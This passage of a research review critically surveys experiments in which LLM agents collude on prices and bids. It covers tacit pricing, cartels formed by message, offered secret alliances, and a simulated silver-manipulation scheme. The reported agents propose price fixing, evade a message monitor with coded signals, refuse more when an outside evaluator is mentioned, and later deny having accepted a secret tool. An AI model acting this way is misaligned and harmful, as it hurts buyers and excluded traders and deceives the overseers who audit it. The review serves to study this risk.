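Checks with a different model, GPT-5-mini, weaken the main conclusion further. Two patient agents reached an average price of 2.31, a patient and an impatient agent reached 2.00, and a pair with unequal information reached 2.09. Each figure comes from five runs. Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between the agents again weakened collusion, because they lowered prices. But the monopoly price is 1.92, so the identical pair had priced above it. If both sellers charged the average price, the patient and impatient pair colluded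 better by profit, earning about 96% of the extra profit available from collusion, compared with only about 14% for the identical pair.

The average price set by patient GPT-5-mini agents fell to 1.04, barely above cost, when they were prompted to avoid collusion. The instruction worked, but few firms would keep using it, because at that price each agent would earn about a tenth of its competitive profit.

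Lee compared models more directly in the four-seller market, using a profit score on which 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is the monopoly outcome. Groups of four agents on the same model scored 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. Despite their low score, the GPT agents weren't competing. Their average price was 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. A group of two Gemini and two Claude agents scored 0.92, while a group with one agent on each of the four models scored 0.02. Overall, mixed groups scored 0.31 and uniform ones 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the seven mixed groups differed significantly from its uniform counterparts on Lee's main test after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons. Mixing models therefore doesn't reliably protect buyers, and the outcome seems to depend on which models are in the market.

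Collusion can also benefit the colluders unequally. When two Gemini agents shared a market with two DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents kept the price high, charging 1.85 on average, while the DeepSeek agents charged 1.79. The DeepSeek agents scored 0.87 and the Gemini agents only 0.59, because a slightly cheaper seller wins many more customers.

### Letting a model rewrite the prompt for profit

A firm might have software rewrite its agent's prompt until profits improve. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) simulated this with two sellers. Both agents started with no extra guidance. After each set of games, another model read the records and gave both agents general advice. Tian forbade the advising model to pass secrets through the advice.

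After three revisions, prices were steadier and each agent's profit was closer to its monopoly level (p = 0.03). The advice was to keep stable price differences, avoid ties and look for the limits of the market. Agents given this advice behaved similarly in markets with different demand that they had not encountered during the revisions.

However, total profit did not change significantly. Agents without the advice were already charging prices above the competitive level, and the advice seems mainly to have made profits steadier and more evenly divided. There is little evidence that it left buyers worse off. The model that wrote the advice also read both sellers' private records and gave them the same instructions, which resembles two competitors hiring the same consultant more than two firms improving their software independently. Giving each seller a separate advice-writing model, with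 access only to that seller's records, would show whether independent firms reach the same result.

### Low bids, with the strategy in the prompt

In auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, Fish and colleagues found results similar to those for pricing. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini Pro agents play a game like the earlier one for server time, in which each bidder's share is proportional to its bid. Two agents each value the whole resource at 2, and in the Nash equilibrium each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5.

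Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round ended up at the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total profit over all rounds recognised that the game was repeated but changed their bids very slowly, and the outcome depended on where their bids started.

The agents lowered their bids together when they received a third prompt, which contained a "Key Insight for Collaboration": if all bidders lower their bids by the same factor, they keep the same shares and pay much less. The prompt also included a goal ("Establish a low-bid cooperation state") and instructions to signal intentions with a low bid, match low bids, and punish anyone who took advantage.

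In one game, Agent 1 lowered its bid to 0.1 and Agent 2 lowered its bid to 0.2. Agent 1 earned 0.57 with a third of the resource, more than before. It calculated that each would earn 0.90 if both bid 0.1, so it held its bid to invite Agent 2 to match it. If Agent 2 did, the seller would collect 0.2 instead of 1.

Yao and colleagues conclude that agents tend to cooperate when they have several rounds and know that one agent's gain need not be another's loss. But the prompt also gave the agents the collusive outcome, the signal and the punishment, so the experiment shows only that they could carry out a collusive plan. The long-term prompt without the insight better tests whether they would find such a plan themselves, and Yao and colleagues report no comparable success with it. They also call the low-bid outcome the best for social welfare, but their measure leaves out the seller. When both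 agents value the resource equally, the bidders save exactly what the seller loses.

Even with these instructions, coordination depended on what the agents could see. In games with more agents, they approached the low-bid outcome if they could see each other's bids, but not if they could see only the total, which doesn't reveal who cheated.

### Finding a focal point

Agents may still coordinate by making the same obvious choice when their prompts contain no plan. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier researchers had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some participants were told just to pick one option from a list, some to guess what another person would choose, and some to try to match another person's choice.

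The measure is the chance that two randomly selected participants choose the same option. If six out of ten participants choose A and four choose B from a list of five options, a random pair matches 47% of the time. Multiplying this by the number of options gives 2.3, compared with about 1 for random choices.

When told just to pick, the models matched each other more often than people did. When told to guess or coordinate, they remained competitive with the Amsterdam participants but did clearly worse than the Nottingham participants. The models did best relative to people when they had no reason to match, which suggests that their matches come more from shared habits than from predicting each other's choices. Models from the same family also matched more often than models in a varied group.

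Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two open models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, and found that more effort did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes worsened it. The larger model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, which is a poor way to coordinate because the researchers had shuffled the list. Asking models for the option most culturally relevant to people raised their performance to or above the human level.

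Aharon and colleagues also tested a game closer to bargaining. Two players each decide who should get each disk on a board. If they agree about a disk, the chosen player receives its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. The GPT-oss models played against recorded choices by students. With the basic prompt, more reasoning made almost no difference to either side's payoff. The models earned 28.2 on average at low reasoning effort, 28.3 at medium and 29.0 at high, while their human partners earned 24.9, 26.8 and 24.6.

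Shared habits also appear in the pricing market. In Lee's experiment, Gemini agents opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. The agents had no price history yet, so they can't have been responding to each other. In four of the 20 all-Gemini games, the price stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half its competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but they would all have earned more by cutting their prices.

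### Coordination or recall of textbook cases

The agents' training data may also have included descriptions of this market, since many papers use the same demand formula and costs, and some give the competitive and monopoly prices. Memorized prices are unlikely to explain all the results, however. Fish and colleagues multiplied the currency by 3.2 or 10 in two-thirds of their runs, and Tian's agents faced several different markets. Keppo and colleagues kept the original numbers, but their two patient agents settled at 1.80, which is neither the competitive nor the monopoly price.

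The agents may have recalled a general lesson, which is harder to rule out. Textbooks teach that price wars hurt every seller, and agents often repeated this. In one run, the larger DeepSeek agent mentioned avoiding price wars 97 times in fewer than 345 rounds. Fish and colleagues also suggest that public documents about competition law, perhaps including studies like theirs, might influence models towards collusive pricing. An agent that follows such a lesson could keep its price high whatever its rival does.

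Agents may also set high prices because they fail to find a better price. Keppo and colleagues checked for this with their main model. As the only seller, it learned the monopoly price to within 1% from sales alone, and two impatient agents ended almost exactly at the competitive price. The patient agents' high prices therefore probably weren't just due to poor searching.

GPT-5-mini's impatient agents, by contrast, ended at an average price of 1.05, far below the competitive price. If both charged 1.05, either could have more than tripled its profit in that round by raising its price to about 1.33. A prompt about patience can change an agent's pricing style as well as its incentives. These agents seem to have taken the instruction to ignore the future as a cue to undercut, without working out which price would earn the most.

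Buyers pay the same price whether agents are coordinating or recalling a lesson from their training, but the cause affects what might lower that price. Hiding sellers' prices from each other should bring prices down if punishment keeps them high, but may not if the agents are following that lesson.

### What a deviation test would add

A deviation test, like the scripted cheat suggested earlier for bidding games, would help show whether punishment keeps prices high. A researcher could take two agents that had settled at 1.80 and make one of them charge 1.61 for a single round. An identical copy of the game without the cut would serve as a control. Fish and colleagues already rewound their games to replace agents' plans, and the same method would work for prices. Lee notes that the simpler programs in the original 2020 study punished such cuts and then returned to the high price.

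In the 100-customer example, the cheater gains 3.7. If its rival responded with one round in which both charged the competitive price, the cheater would lose 10.5, so even a brief punishment would make cheating unprofitable.

Lee's data include something close to this test, because agents sometimes undercut each other without being told to. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18%. These were the models whose uniform groups colluded most. A seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the other three held theirs would raise its profit by about 70%, so such rare responses look like weak protection against cheating. But Lee counts any undercut of at least a cent, and an agent may reasonably ignore a one-cent cut and still punish a large one. A scripted cut of 20 or 50 cents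 would show whether agents punish large cuts.

The experimenter could also replace one seller with a script that always charges 1.80. A profit-maximising agent should discover that the script never retaliates, and cut its price to about 1.61. If the agent stays at 1.80 for hundreds of rounds, its high price doesn't depend on its rival, and "collusion" is probably the wrong word for high prices between two such agents.

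## Experiments in which agents can talk: cartels formed in conversation

When sellers can exchange messages, they don't have to infer each other's plans from past prices. One seller can propose a price and the others can agree to it. But the agreement isn't binding, and each seller can still gain by undercutting the agreed price.

### Two firms with and without conversation

*Shall We Team Up* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison of pricing games with and without conversation. Two GPT-4 agents each ran a firm and set prices for up to 1,200 rounds. The competitive price was 6, and the price that maximised the firms' joint profit was 8. In the games with conversation, the agents talked before setting prices and could discuss anything. The prompts didn't mention cooperation or price wars.

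Without conversation, the agents began to raise their prices after about 200 rounds and settled near 7 by round 400, achieving half the possible price increase. With conversation, they made explicit agreements within the first 30 rounds and then raised prices step by step to about 8, achieving nearly all of the possible increase.

The early agreements were vague. In round 20, one agent suggested trying different prices while keeping "a reasonable price difference", and the other agreed. Later they agreed on exact prices, and their prices fluctuated less.

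Wu and colleagues also took a game in which agents had talked for 400 rounds and continued it for 200 rounds without conversation. Prices fell to between 7 and 8. The agents had the same history as in the original game, so this is good evidence that conversation was keeping the price near 8.

Wu and colleagues ran each setting only five times, mainly with one version of GPT-4, and call the work a proof of concept. They argue that the slow rise in prices shows that agents learned to cooperate during the game rather than applying prior knowledge. But an agent with prior knowledge that price fixing is profitable would still need time to find the best price.

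In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026) ran similar two-seller markets in English and Portuguese. Prices again rose above the competitive level without any instruction to collude, and the language affected the outcome. According to Stanford Computational Antitrust, the journal that published the study, conversation also amplified other behaviour, including imitated concern about collusion. An agent can express such concern and still charge a high price, so researchers need to compare agents' messages with their prices.

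### How a double auction works

In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks. The software pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest bid with the next lowest ask, and so on, and a pair trades if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Suppose buyers bid $94, $91 and $88, and sellers ask $89, $92 and $95. Only the $94 bid and the $89 ask trade, at the midpoint of $91.50 under the rules that Agrawal and colleagues used. If all three sellers had held out for $95, they would have sold nothing.

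In Agrawal and colleagues' metal auction, each lot was worth $80 to sellers and $100 to buyers, and each agent could trade one lot per round. The researchers set opening asks at random between $95 and $100 and opening bids between $80 and $85, so sellers could collude just by agreeing not to lower their asks.

Agrawal and colleagues ran ten sessions in which GPT-4.1 sellers could message one another and ten in which they couldn't. GPT-4.1-mini then scored each seller's plans and private notes for coordination. Sellers that could talk scored significantly higher. Their asks stayed above the competitive price of $90 on average and became more alike over time. Sellers that couldn't talk stopped asking for more than the competitive price after about ten rounds.

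The coordination score excluded the messages, but sellers wrote about them in their notes. One recorded that "messaging among sellers confirms a unified front". The channel could therefore raise the score just by giving sellers something to write down. GPT-4.1-mini gave very consistent scores when it judged the same 500 rounds ten times, but that doesn't show the scores were accurate. The narrowing spread of asks is also ambiguous, because competition can push sellers towards a common price as well.

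### Higher prices and fewer sales

The table gives the average trade price with its 95% confidence interval, and the combined profit of the five sellers. The last column is a rough estimate of how many of a possible 150 lots they sold, calculated by dividing their profit by the average margin over $80.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' profit | Lots sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 | 79 |
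| Messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 sellers, mixed buyers | $91.44 (89.57–93.22) | $603 | 53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, mixed buyers | $88.63 (86.33–90.97) | $536 | 62 |
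| Three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers, mixed buyers | $89.37 (87.82–90.97) | $638 | 68 |

The sellers that could talk tried to collude. They got a higher price per lot but earned less in total, apparently because they sold about half as many lots. The intervals for both price and profit overlap, so these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, buyers lost more than sellers did. By the same rough method, the buyers' combined gain fell from about $980 to about $410.

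Differences between models were also uncertain. GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, which more readily lowered their asks to make a sale. The group that mixed the two models earned the highest average profit, with prices just below the competitive level. But the intervals for price and profit overlap across all three groups, so this is weak evidence that mixing models helps either side.

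Pressure from management had a much clearer effect. Agrawal and colleagues added a message from the company's chief executive saying that management tracked the average price of each seller's trades and would "decommission" any seller that failed to maintain healthy margins. The average price rose to about $96, and sales fell to about 23 lots. In round ten of one session, a seller noted that "coalition discipline" had held and that nobody had sold anything.

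These sellers may not have colluded more. The message rewarded a high average price, which a seller can achieve by selling rarely, so each had a reason to hold out for a high price regardless of what the others did. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

In the oversight condition, the prompt warned sellers that they would lose their trading licence if they colluded. Another agent read their messages, and if it found strong evidence of collusion, the software limited every later message to five characters. Some sellers kept trying to collude, with messages such as "wait", "~" or a downward arrow. Prices were still clearly lower than when sellers could talk freely, and about the same as when they had no channel. The experiment can't separate the effects of the warning, the monitoring and the character limit. When the chief executive's message was also present, oversight made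 almost no difference to the price.

### Price fixing in eight rounds

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, an unreviewed report posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar market with three buyers and three sellers. They traded for eight rounds and could see past trades but not their rivals' current offers. They could also send messages through a channel described in the prompt as similar to WhatsApp. The prompt included instructions for sending a message or staying silent but no suggested topics.

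OpenAI's o3 model read the game logs and gave agents an "illegality score" out of 10. The table shows how often each model scored at least 7.

| Developer | Model | Games scoring 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 | 75% |
| xAI | Grok 3 Mini Beta, high reasoning | 30% |
| xAI | Grok 3 Beta, no reasoning | 19% |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 71% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 26% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 62% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 51% |
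| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 23% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, no reasoning | 36% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4, no reasoning | 32% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 235B | 57% |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 47% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% |

Many of the messages were unambiguously collusive. A DeepSeek R1 seller proposed a minimum ask of $110 in the opening round to prevent undercutting. A GPT-4o seller arranged for sellers to take turns winning. One would ask 70 and win the current round, and the other would ask 71 and win the next.

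With messages between sellers switched off, some sellers made arrangements with buyers. Claude Opus 4 told a buyer, "I'll ask 40, you bid 64, clearing at 52." In an auction that matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, these offers would rank ahead of more moderate ones, such as a bid and an ask of 52, so the pair could trade at 52 while shutting out their rivals. This can harm the excluded traders, but it is quite different from sellers agreeing to raise prices, and the score doesn't separate the two.

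The messages are good evidence that these models sometimes propose price fixing. The percentages are much weaker evidence of how often they do, or of which models do it most, because the report doesn't give the number of games behind them and o3 judged a market in which it also played. The report quotes agents' proposals but has no systematic record of whether the other agents complied or whether buyers paid more than they would have without the channel.

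Some games also seem to have included several models, because the same game number is listed under more than one model. In one such game, o3 credited both Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with starting the sellers' rotation scheme. A model's rate may therefore depend partly on the other models in its games and on which agent the judge blamed.

### What the wording of the goal contributed

Each agent had instructions to "maximize cumulative profit across the whole trading session". Its prompt also described it as "solely" an execution algorithm and placed strategy and risk checks outside its mandate, under a separate system. An agent could reasonably infer that someone else was responsible for checking whether a trade was legal.

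The report includes no tests of other prompt wordings, so it doesn't show how much this one mattered or what would happen if the prompt told agents to obey competition law. An experimenter could start by removing only the sentence about the execution algorithm, leaving the profit goal unchanged.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* does vary the wording, but on a very small scale. Three sellers had identical products and a cost of 10. They set prices for ten rounds and could broadcast a message in each round. The cheapest seller got the whole sale, and sellers that tied for the lowest price split it. At a shared price of 15, each seller earned a third of the profit, and any of them could have nearly tripled its profit by charging slightly less.

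The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices trended upwards or the winning price stayed at 15 or more. One run out of five met this definition when the prompt gave a basic instruction to maximise total profit. None did when the prompt also advised sellers to value long-term returns, and three did when it added a patient, reward-seeking personality.

Even the difference between none and three could easily be chance with five runs per prompt. The experiment also had no version without messages, so it doesn't show what conversation contributed. None of the three pricing prompts warned against collusion, so they don't test the paper's more general conclusion that warnings in prompts are often not enough to prevent such behaviour.

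### An alliance built on favours

Another experiment in the same paper produced an alliance among three agents, A, B and C, that shared one processor. Each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The price of processor time rose fivefold after the first 20 hours. If the agents took turns, their first stages would use 18 of the 20 cheaper hours, and none of them could afford to finish its job.

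An agent that had just completed a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. By doing this for each other, A and C could complete both their jobs in exactly 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 20 hours. B would then complete nothing, because it couldn't afford even one stage at the higher price.

A moved C forward in four of six trials and never moved B forward. In some logs it described helping C as "creating an ally", and in others as a free way to unsettle its competitors. C moved A forward in four trials and B in two. When moving another agent forward was free, A and C tended to take all the cheap hours. When it cost $80, A stopped helping once its own job was done, and C completed only its first stage.

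This resembles the alliances in the strategy games, which lasted only while both partners needed each other. It also didn't depend on conversation. All three agents received the same updates about the queue, including whether anyone had moved another agent, so a favour could serve as an invitation to cooperate. A probably chose C mainly because B was already next in line. A reasoned that moving B forward would change nothing.

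### What a message channel adds

Agents collude faster when they can exchange messages. Wu's silent agents took hundreds of rounds to settle on a high price, while sellers in the eight-round market proposed one in the first round. Tacit coordination on prices would have had little time to develop in such a short game.

Messages also let sellers agree on a specific price. Without them, sellers may all want a higher price but not know which one the others have in mind. Sellers who can talk can even assign each seller a different price or decide whose turn it is to win, which would be hard to work out from past prices alone.

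Hiding a number from a monitor is harder. In another test in *Emergent Risks*, one agent tried to pass the number 35,000 to another while a third blocked any message with numerical content. The two agents had not agreed on a code in advance, and GPT-4o mini failed in all ten runs. Stronger models might do better. Sellers also don't always need to send a number, since a message such as "wait" can be enough to hold an existing price.

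Messages also provide evidence of intent. A high price could come from habit or a poor search, but neither easily explains a message like "let's all ask at least 70." One message shows only what its sender proposed. To establish that a cartel formed, researchers would need to show that other agents accepted the proposal and then charged the agreed price. They could record every agreed price and compare it with the next round of asks.

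Merely having a channel may also prompt sellers to collude, as Agrawal and colleagues expected. An experimenter could test this by letting sellers write messages but delivering none of them. If asks stayed high anyway, the channel's presence would matter more than the conversation.

### Told only to make a profit

One objection to most of these experiments is that the agents had a profit goal and usually no instruction to obey the law, so they had been given no reason not to fix prices. On this view, the experiments show only that models pursue the goal they are given.

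Defenders of the experiments can reply that firms will give their agents similar goals. In a survey of the field, *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, Ghaemi argues that incentives to maximise reward can lead agents to coordinate even if nobody programmed them to collude. Leaving the law out of the prompt doesn't reduce the harm to buyers. Human sales managers also have profit targets, which don't entitle them to fix prices.

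Models also seem to recognise price fixing as a problem. One of the overseen GPT-4.1 sellers planned a message that would gather information "without signaling collusion or price fixing", although its prompt had warned it about collusion but not mentioned price fixing. Models given the same prompt colluded at rates ranging from 19% to 75% in the eight-round market. This suggests that the goal alone doesn't explain the behaviour, but the rates are too uncertain to establish it.

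The reply works as a warning to firms, since an agent with a profit goal, a channel to its competitors and no other constraint may well propose a cartel. But the objection still limits what the experiments show about the models themselves, because a model that fixes prices when given only a profit goal might stop if its instructions included one sentence about the law. In the silent pricing market, an instruction to avoid collusion brought GPT-5-mini's prices down almost to cost. Researchers could add the same instruction to the auctions, with and without the message channel. They would also need to record how agents respond to a rival's proposal, since an agent that never suggests a cartel may still accept one.

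## Experiments that offer a collusive arrangement and vary how it is described

In the last section's markets, agents had to come up with a cartel themselves. Zeng and Rudzicz instead offered agents a secret alliance, described in six ways, and counted how often they joined.

### An openly unfair offer

Four agents play a game, and one of them is offered a secret tool, either a private channel or a set of strategic hints. It can refuse without penalty. If it accepts, it names a partner, and the pair gets the tool only if the partner also accepts. In the main game, Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down, say what the cards are, and risk elimination if the next player catches them bluffing.

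Even when the offer described the tool as unfair, ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the four smallest accepted all 4,000 offers they received. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused every time.

Accepting an offer didn't always lead to an alliance. When GPT-4.1 accepted a hint offer, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude always declined, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's hint offers produced a working pair. One model that refuses can block many alliances, at least when others keep choosing it.

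Zeng and Rudzicz also let four small models keep playing with the tools. In Liar's Bar, pairs with the private channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%. Their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game, while the other players averaged 3.1, compared with 3.9 in games without a tool. In Cleanup, where players pick apples and must keep a shared river clean, the other players were harmed much more. Their average fell from 5.5 apples per game to 0.3 after the pair got the channel. But the pair's average also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9, so by this measure the result doesn't meet the researchers' definition of collusion, which requires the pair to gain. Zeng and Rudzicz point instead to the pair's cumulative scores, which ended higher than in games without a tool.

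### Strategic benefit against fairness

Zeng and Rudzicz collected 40 explanations from GPT-4.1 for accepting the tool and 40 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for refusing it. Both models often acknowledged that the tool was unfair, but GPT-4.1 justified its choice by the strategic benefit and Claude by fairness.

Claude's behaviour doesn't entirely fit its explanation. It also refused two tools described as fair and open to all players, so it may simply turn down unexpected help in a game. Qwen2.5-72B accepted both fair tools every time, so concern for fairness explains its refusals much better than it explains Claude's.

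GPT-4.1's choice depended partly on the usual prompt's instruction to maximise survival and points. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed that instruction, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%. In a separate sample of 20 offers without the instruction, it refused 18 and mentioned fairness in every refusal. But it still accepted the private channel every time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hints and 68% for the channel, while the acceptance rates of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the eight open-weight models didn't change. The scoring rules stayed in the prompt, so agents could still infer that points mattered.

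### Six descriptions of the same tool

The table shows how often four of the models accepted the channel and the hints under each wording.

| Wording (channel / hints) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4.1 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: secret and unfair | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Neutral | 100% / 49% | 58% / 90% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| No mention of the game's designer | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 52% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
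| No "unfair" label | 0% / 0% | 0% / 86% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Ethical concerns | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 81% / 83% |
| Ethical concerns and possible penalties | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 42% / 52% |

The neutral wording still offered the pair private, exclusive access to the channel, but it did not mention unfairness or fighting the other players. With this wording, Claude went from refusal to full acceptance. Removing only the word "unfair", or only the statement that the game's designer had chosen the agent, had no effect on Claude. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that a model that refuses an openly unfair offer may still accept the same tool under another description.

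That conclusion is sound, but the neutral wording changes the information the agent has as well as the tone of the offer. An agent could have worked out that a private advantage in a competitive game hurts the other players. Claude either didn't work this out or didn't act on it, and we can't tell which from the acceptance rates. It would help to ask agents, after they accept, whether the tool disadvantages anyone.

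A neutral tone might also lead models to accept any offer. To test this, Zeng and Rudzicz offered two harmless tools, available to everyone, in similarly neutral wording. Claude accepted one 37% of the time and never accepted the other, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted neither. Both models accepted a secret advantage more often than help that everyone could have. Perhaps they usually declined the harmless tools because these would help their rivals equally.

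Raising ethical concerns had the most consistent effect. It cut acceptance to between 0% and 16% in the eight larger models, and only three small models still accepted more than half the time. Warning these three of penalties as well cut their acceptance further, to between 33% and 65%. But the same warning raised Mixtral's acceptance of the hints from 0% to 52%, which is hard to explain as a response to incentives.

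The wording also affected newer models. Under the unfair wording, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the channel 6% of the time and the hints 68%, while GPT-5.5 accepted the channel 10% of the time and the hints 28%. Claude Opus 5 always accepted the channel and never the hints, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused both. Under the neutral wording, all four models always accepted both tools, except that Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the hints 56% of the time.

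Claude Sonnet 5 refused even the neutral offers when the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator, including one who could not see its decision. Models may therefore refuse more often in tests than they would elsewhere. A model's own account also cannot replace a record of what it did. When Zeng and Rudzicz later asked the newer models whether they had accepted a secret tool, the models denied it in 72 of 456 cases.

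### One request to move the price of silver

The neutral wording in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment left out a harm. Margolin (2026), in *A Push Down the Mountain*, kept the harmful request and varied the reason for going along with it. The simulation is based on a US lawsuit over the London silver market, whose complaint quotes chats between traders at major banks who coordinated trades to move the price. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, plays Deutsche Bank's silver trader, whose job is to serve clients, manage risk and maximise profit.

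Each episode covers 46 dated chats from 2007 to 2013, with 58 scripted messages from the bank UBS. On five trading days in 2011, the agent sees the silver price every 15 minutes and can trade. It also sees its clients' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a set level, and similar orders that buy if the price rises to one. Pushing the price to such a level triggers the order at the client's expense. UBS asks the agent six times to help push the price, and Margolin counts the agent as going along if it trades in the direction UBS wants.

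UBS first asks for help pushing down the price of silver. The neutral version gives no reason. The loss version adds that both banks will lose money if the price stays up, and the gain version adds that both will profit if it falls. The blame and credit versions repeat these claims but present the outcome as depending on the agent. These last four versions are all cost-benefit framings, though here the experimenter wrote them instead of the agents. None of the examples is a clear appeal to shared values.

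Margolin ran ten episodes with each wording. The chat column covers days without trading, when the agent could only talk.

| UBS's wording | Agreed in chat | Went along in trades | Clients' losses, all ten episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20% | 5% | $0.76 million |
| Loss | 80% | 25% | $1.77 million |
| Gain | 13% | 10% | $1.21 million |
| Blame | 69% | 33% | $2.81 million |
| Credit | 28% | 18% | $1.27 million |

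The loss and blame wordings clearly raised both agreement and trading. The credit wording also raised trading (p = 0.046), but that result would not be significant after correcting for testing four wordings. The gain wording had no clear effect on either.

The neutral version gives the agent no reason to help, so the loss version could win more agreement simply because it gives one. Comparing losses with gains avoids this problem because both versions give a reason. The agent went along with 29% of requests that mentioned losses (loss and blame) and 14% of those that mentioned gains (gain and credit). This 15-point gap is the best evidence in the study that the kind of reason matters.

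Even these versions don't describe exactly the same facts. In one example, UBS claimed that both banks were losing money, although the agent held no silver and had lost nothing. The wording about losses may have worked partly because the agent believed a false claim about its own position.

The effect also comes mostly from the first two of the six requests in each episode. By Margolin's percentages, those two account for 48 of the 52 trades that went along with a framed request. UBS always made its requests in the same order, so the wording may have lost its effect as the episode went on, or the later requests may have been harder to act on.

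Wording had no clear effect on a second model, Ministral 3 14B, which went along with 27% of neutral requests and 13% to 33% of framed ones, in five episodes per wording. Margolin describes the manuscript as work in progress, and its main result has so far held for only one small model.

### Management, a second bank and the agent's own record

Margolin also applied similar pressure through a memo from the agent's own management. The memo either reported a $4 million loss and threatened to close the trading desk after another loss, or reported a profit and promised expansion. The agent then traded 10 to 19 times as much before UBS's first message of the day, but its participation in UBS's scheme didn't clearly change. The chief executive's message in the metal auction also changed how sellers traded, but the results didn't show that they colluded more.

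Support from a second bank had a larger effect. When that bank endorsed each of UBS's requests in the same wording, participation rose from 18% to 40% with the credit wording. It rose from 33% to 48% with the blame wording, which could be chance, and changed little with the other wordings.

Margolin returned to saved decisions and varied the wording of UBS's latest request and of the earlier conversation separately. With neutral wording in both, the estimated probability of going along with the request was 18%. Framing only the latest request raised it to between 25% and 30%, framing only the earlier conversation raised it to 41% on average, and framing both raised it to 44%. Most of the effect therefore came from the earlier conversation.

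That conversation includes the agent's own replies, and when Margolin replaced them all with scripted agreement, the probability rose by 14.6 points. In another experiment, the agent saw a real trader's old messages presented as its own. These messages barely affected its trades. The agent went along with 12% of requests when it had no inherited messages, and with 10%, 17% and 12% when it had 1, 15 and 45, respectively. But its agreement in chat rose from 15% with no inherited messages to 39% with 15.

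Framing also made the agent less likely to recognise the request as manipulation. When Margolin asked it directly at saved decisions whether it was, the probability of a yes fell from 27% with a neutral request to 12–15% with a framed one. The answer didn't predict whether the agent would go along with the request, since the probability of a yes was almost the same either way.

### Changing the model's internal state

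As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, and these lists make up the model's internal state. Margolin measured the difference between this state after a loss message and after a neutral one, then added that difference to the state while the model read other text. If framing works by putting the model into a "loss" state, adding the difference should make the model more likely to accept the collusive arrangement.

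The planned test found the opposite. Adding the difference lowered the probability of going along by 6.4 points compared with random changes of the same size, and subtracting it raised the probability by 9.2 points.

Margolin then took states from documents full of phrases about loss, gain, blame or credit, and kept each state active for whole episodes. With the loss and blame states, the agent refused all 60 requests in words but went along with two in its trades. With the gain and credit states, it went along with 19 of 60, compared with 4 of 30 when nothing was added (p = 0.051). This reverses the pattern for UBS's wording, where losses had the stronger effect.

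The difference between the states disappeared when they were tested at a single saved decision, where UBS asked the agent to sell through a client's stop-loss order. With one of the four states switched on just for that reply, the agent sold in 37 of 40 replies, compared with 1 of 10 with no added state and 0 of 10 with a random change. Margolin suggests that the loss and blame states prevented collusion over whole episodes because the agent's early refusals stayed in the conversation and influenced its later choices. This explanation fits the other evidence about conversation history, but the test used only one decision.

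These interventions mainly show that the model's choice is easy to disturb. They don't explain why UBS's loss wording worked, because the states from the documents were almost unrelated to those UBS's messages produced. Margolin also chose which layer to change after trying 20, and at some layers random changes alone moved the probability by up to 20 points.

### How regret measures harm to a team

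A trade in UBS's direction might have been the agent's own idea, and its effect on the market is hard to judge without knowing what the agent should have done. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using cooperative tasks for which they can calculate the best outcome. In one task, six agents divide up software tickets. Each agent has private information about its skills and time. They discuss who should do what, and then each claims one ticket or none. The team scores more for completing tickets, especially urgent ones, and less for high costs or for two agents claiming the same ticket.

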